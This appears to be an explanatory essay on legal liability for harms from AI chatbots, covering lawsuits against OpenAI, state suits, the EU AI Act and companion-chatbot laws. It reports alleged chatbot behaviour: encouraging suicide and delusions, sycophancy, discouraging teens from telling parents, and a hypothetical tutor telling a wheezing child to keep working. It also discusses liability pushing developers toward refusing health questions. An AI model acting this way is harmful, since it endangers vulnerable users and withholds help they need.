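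A developer with a billion users can be nearly certain that some of them will become violent, but not know which ones. That knowledge may be enough to justify requiring the developer to have general safeguards, but it is a weak basis for blaming the company for one user's crime. The argument for blame is easier to make when employees have reviewed the user's account, as they had in the Tumbler Ridge case.

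Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. One lawsuit, in state court, centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and another, in federal court, on whether it contributed to his. In April, the federal judge refused OpenAI's request to halt the case before him because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule on whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

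Even if causation is proven, a jury can divide the blame. If it values a family's loss at $1 million and finds the user 30% at fault, the family would generally receive $700,000 in California. In Florida, the family would usually receive nothing if the user was more than half at fault. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use could reduce what the company owes without defeating the claim.

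Since January 2026, California has also barred any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute what caused the harm and argue that others were at fault.

### Whether an answer is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including through court-ordered damages. A developer can argue that ChatGPT's answers are the developer's own speech, or that users have a right to receive them. Character Technologies made similar arguments in the *Garcia* case. Judge Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

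Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that supporters of strong speech protection worry people could no longer create freely if juries held them liable for harmful behaviour by a tiny fraction of their audience. This is a real concern, since a novel about suicide may also reach someone at risk. The law professor Mary Anne Franks replies that even if chatbot output is speech, the Constitution doesn't protect all speech. Some states, for instance, make it a crime to tell someone to kill themselves.

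A court could avoid much of this dispute by treating a chatbot's design separately from its answers. It could order a company to verify ages or remind users to take breaks without forbidding any particular idea. An order to stop the chatbot from agreeing with delusions would be harder to separate from speech, because it would restrict what the chatbot says.

### Immunity for content posted by others

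US law protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a court can't treat a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook. This protection doesn't cover a company that helped create or develop the material.

ChatGPT composes its answers, which makes OpenAI look more like an author than a host. The politicians who wrote Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it doesn't cover generative AI. Courts don't have to follow their view, and OpenAI could have a better argument for immunity in some cases, such as when ChatGPT searches the web and quotes a page accurately.

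Plaintiffs try to avoid the immunity by suing over features that the company chose. Mondaq lists humanlike design, persistent memory and interactions that encourage people to keep using the product. The same approach has had some success against social media companies. Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, reports that a California judge again refused to apply the immunity to claims that apps harmed young users' mental health, and sent three cases to trial, the first due to begin on 27 January 2026. Chatbot plaintiffs arguably have an easier task, because social media companies could at least show that other people wrote most of the posts.

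### Where the private cases stand

Many of the private lawsuits against OpenAI are now in one California proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. A February 2026 court order joined 12 of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs had filed in several counties, and *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of them, explains that the cases share questions of law and fact. One San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman, can therefore decide those questions before trial, but each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative.

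*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the proceeding included about two dozen lawsuits in July, when lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. Focal News counted 33 by 1 December. The number mostly reflects how many people have found a lawyer, so it is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT causes harm.

One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father, Charbel Habib, told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT had convinced his son that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's October 2025 improvements were already in place when he died,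 so his case may test the current safeguards more directly than the older cases do.

Swift expects the litigation could last for years, but courts can act sooner when a danger is immediate. In April 2026, a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her former partner off ChatGPT, alleging that he had used it to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing on 6 May. OpenAI had already suspended it. The order gave the woman some protection but did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

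### The lawsuits by nine states

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint has ten counts, including public nuisance and unfair collection of children's data, and most of them name Sam Altman personally. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and made teenagers dependent on it. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the US privacy group EPIC, the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to restrict the company's collection of children's data. EPIC argues that no law exempts AI, so states don't have to wait for a statute that mentions chatbots.

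Later in June, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of states was investigating OpenAI, which said it was cooperating. Then on 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states coordinated their suits, used the same outside lawyers and repeated long passages word for word across their complaints.

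The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful. They say it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and helped with suicide and violence. They also argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that users would trust it and keep talking.

The suits rely mainly on state consumer protection laws, with some differences:

- Iowa uses its Consumer Fraud Act, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, and has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.
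- Arizona challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents.
- Montana adds a claim under state privacy law about the collection of data, particularly from children.

The states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A consumer protection case seems a poor way to settle whether a model is aligned, because a judge would have to decide what counts as alignment when researchers don't agree on how to measure it.

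OpenAI replied that it has protections for children that many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also asked for policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). That is a reasonable point about future rules, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled its customers.

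Timing may help OpenAI more. All of the incidents in the states' suits may predate the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A safer product today could persuade a court that an order to change the product is unnecessary, though it wouldn't excuse false statements made last year. The states could respond by citing the tests in which parental alerts failed to arrive.

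Nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims, and they could rule differently. A settlement may come before any ruling, as the social media cases suggest. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children, ending a trial and resolving nearly every state's claims. A similar deal could change ChatGPT quickly but leave the main legal questions about chatbots undecided.

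### How EU law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties before anyone is hurt. It defines some terms differently from how this field uses them. A "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work. An insurer that sells a chatbot app under its own brand can therefore be the app's provider, even if the model inside it is OpenAI's and OpenAI is the model's provider.

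Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models, give the companies that build on them information about capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers whose models were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

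The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for a list of high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, some school assessments, emergency medical triage and legal research for judges. Providers of these systems must manage risks, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover purely military systems, so it would not apply to software like Maven.

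Whether a system is on the Act's high-risk list depends on its intended purpose, which is hard to apply to an assistant with no single purpose. The Act deals with this partly by shifting responsibility. An organisation that changes a general-purpose system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes the provider of the high-risk system. For example, a school that uses an ordinary assistant to mark exams could take on the testing and documentation duties of a software company.

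The original provider must normally help by sharing information and technical access, but it need not hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the provider's terms could therefore leave much of the work to a school that can't do it. The rule makes sense when only the school knows about the new use, but less so when the provider knows that thousands of schools are doing the same thing.

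Fine-tuning raises a similar question about who is responsible for the model itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Very few deployers come close to that threshold, yet fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can weaken a model's refusals, so a company can make a model more dangerous without becoming its provider.

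### Companion-chatbot laws and the British gap

California and New York regulate chatbots that act as companions. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to operators, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users. Operators must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

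New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires both a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a person. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

The laws differ in how easily they apply to a general-purpose assistant. California's law covers a chatbot "capable of" meeting a user's social needs, which probably describes ChatGPT, though it exempts bots that only do work such as customer service. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a continuing human relationship, so OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT for other purposes, even if many users treat it as a friend.

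In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and pornography. Ofcom could investigate Grok's images because they appeared on X. As passed, the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, can't search the web and doesn't produce pornography. The same dangerous advice could therefore fall under the Act if an assistant finds it through a web search, but not if the model generates it unaided.

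The UK government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would help with images of child abuse, but much bad advice is legal, such as telling someone with a blood clot to wait until morning. Injured people in the UK can sue for negligence, but it is uncertain whether the country's strict liability law, which dates from 1987, applies to software that isn't part of a physical product.

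### A worked example: the tutoring app

Suppose a company builds a maths tutor for 11-year-olds on a developer's general-purpose model. The tutor remembers each pupil and chats with them about their day. The company has instructed it in the system prompt to keep pupils on task. During an exercise, a girl with asthma types that she is wheezing. The bot encourages her to finish two more questions before looking for her inhaler, and she ends up in hospital.

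| | Developer of the model | Tutoring company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must give the company information about the model's abilities and limits; must also assess large-scale risks if the model is among the most powerful | Must make clear that the tutor is an AI; has high-risk duties from December 2027 if the app assesses pupils and uses the results to guide their learning |
| California | No companion-chatbot duties for this app, because it doesn't operate it; may be liable if its model was defective or it was careless | Has companion-chatbot duties if the tutor can meet a child's social needs; may be liable for the app's design or its own carelessness |

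A child can mention an asthma attack to any homework app, but in the EU the company's duties depend heavily on whether the app also assesses pupils and chooses their next lesson. If it does, the company will have to identify foreseeable risks to children and test for them. If the app only explains homework, the company mainly has to tell pupils that they are talking to an AI.

The AI Act doesn't provide compensation for the girl, but a separate EU directive on product liability could if the app reached the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. The family could sue the tutoring company as the app's manufacturer and, if the model itself was defective, the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component. A court can order the companies to disclose evidence and may presume that the product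 was defective if they refuse.

California's companion-chatbot law would probably not help her much even if it covered the tutor. The tutor's replies did not mention suicide or sex, and a break reminder after three hours would have come too late. The family would have to rely on negligence and product liability. A newer California companion-chatbot law, which requires child-safety risk assessments and audits, might have prompted the company to find the fault before launch.

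A court could use the conversation records to divide the blame. If the unmodified model tells a wheezing child to get her inhaler, and the tutor fails to do so only when the company has instructed it to stay on task, most of the blame belongs with the company. If the model gives the same bad answer without that instruction, the developer may bear more of it. The family needs the system prompt and the model version to run this comparison, so rules on disclosing evidence are very important.

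### Whether developers should be strictly liable

The main argument for strict liability is that the developer can do the most to make a model safer and can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers. An injured family can't inspect the training data or reconstruct the decisions that led to a release. Proving carelessness may take years and require experts only a large law firm can afford. Strict liability also makes a company pay for harm it might otherwise treat as someone else's problem.

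This argument is particularly strong for people who never chose to use the assistant, such as the woman in the stalking case, who agreed to no terms and received no benefit from ChatGPT. It is also strong for children, because the law doesn't usually treat their judgement as equal to an adult's. It is weaker for an adult who invents a story to get round a safeguard, since a company can't prevent every deception.

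The most serious objection is that liability could discourage useful answers. Suppose an assistant answers a million questions about chest pain. It persuades 500 people to get treatment that saves their lives, but wrongly reassures 20 others, who die. At five cents a conversation, the developer would earn $50,000. If it had to pay $2 million for each death, it would owe $40 million, and it would receive nothing for the 500 lives saved. The developer would save money by refusing all such questions, even though 480 more people would die.

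The example exaggerates what most plaintiffs want, because strict liability still requires a defect. A court that weighed risks against benefits would count the 500 people as well as the 20. But juries hear from the family of someone who died, not from the people who got home safely. Courts also rarely hold a company liable for declining to answer, so refusing to help may be the safest legal choice. Refusals would hurt people with no doctor nearby more than people who can easily see one.

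Developers have options other than answering everything or refusing. OpenAI's safe-completion training made answers safer and more helpful on many sensitive questions, and liability would encourage more work of that kind. Liability would probably push developers hardest towards refusal where nobody yet knows how to make answers safer.

Strict liability for developers could also make deployers less careful. If the developer always paid, a toymaker would have little reason to test its AI teddy bear in long conversations. Making both companies liable, and letting whichever pays recover a share from the other, would give each some incentive to be careful. But if a small deployer had no money to contribute, the developer would pay for mistakes it couldn't control.

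Strict liability seems easiest to justify for features that developers control and can test in advance, such as an alert to parents that doesn't arrive or a memory feature that helps sustain a delusion. Negligence seems better suited to the content of individual answers, where some mistakes are unavoidable and the willingness to answer that can cause harm also helps people. Courts would still face difficult cases in between, such as sycophancy, which results from training but appears in the wording of individual answers.

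A compensation fund is another possibility. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several companies out of making vaccines in the United States, and Congress created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays people for certain injuries without proof of fault. A levy on assistants could finance a similar fund and would make developers less afraid to answer health questions. But the vaccine fund relies on a list of recognised injuries and the period in which each should appear after a dose. Researchers can't yet draw up such a list for chatbots, since they still disagree about whether long conversations cause psychosis or only make it worse.
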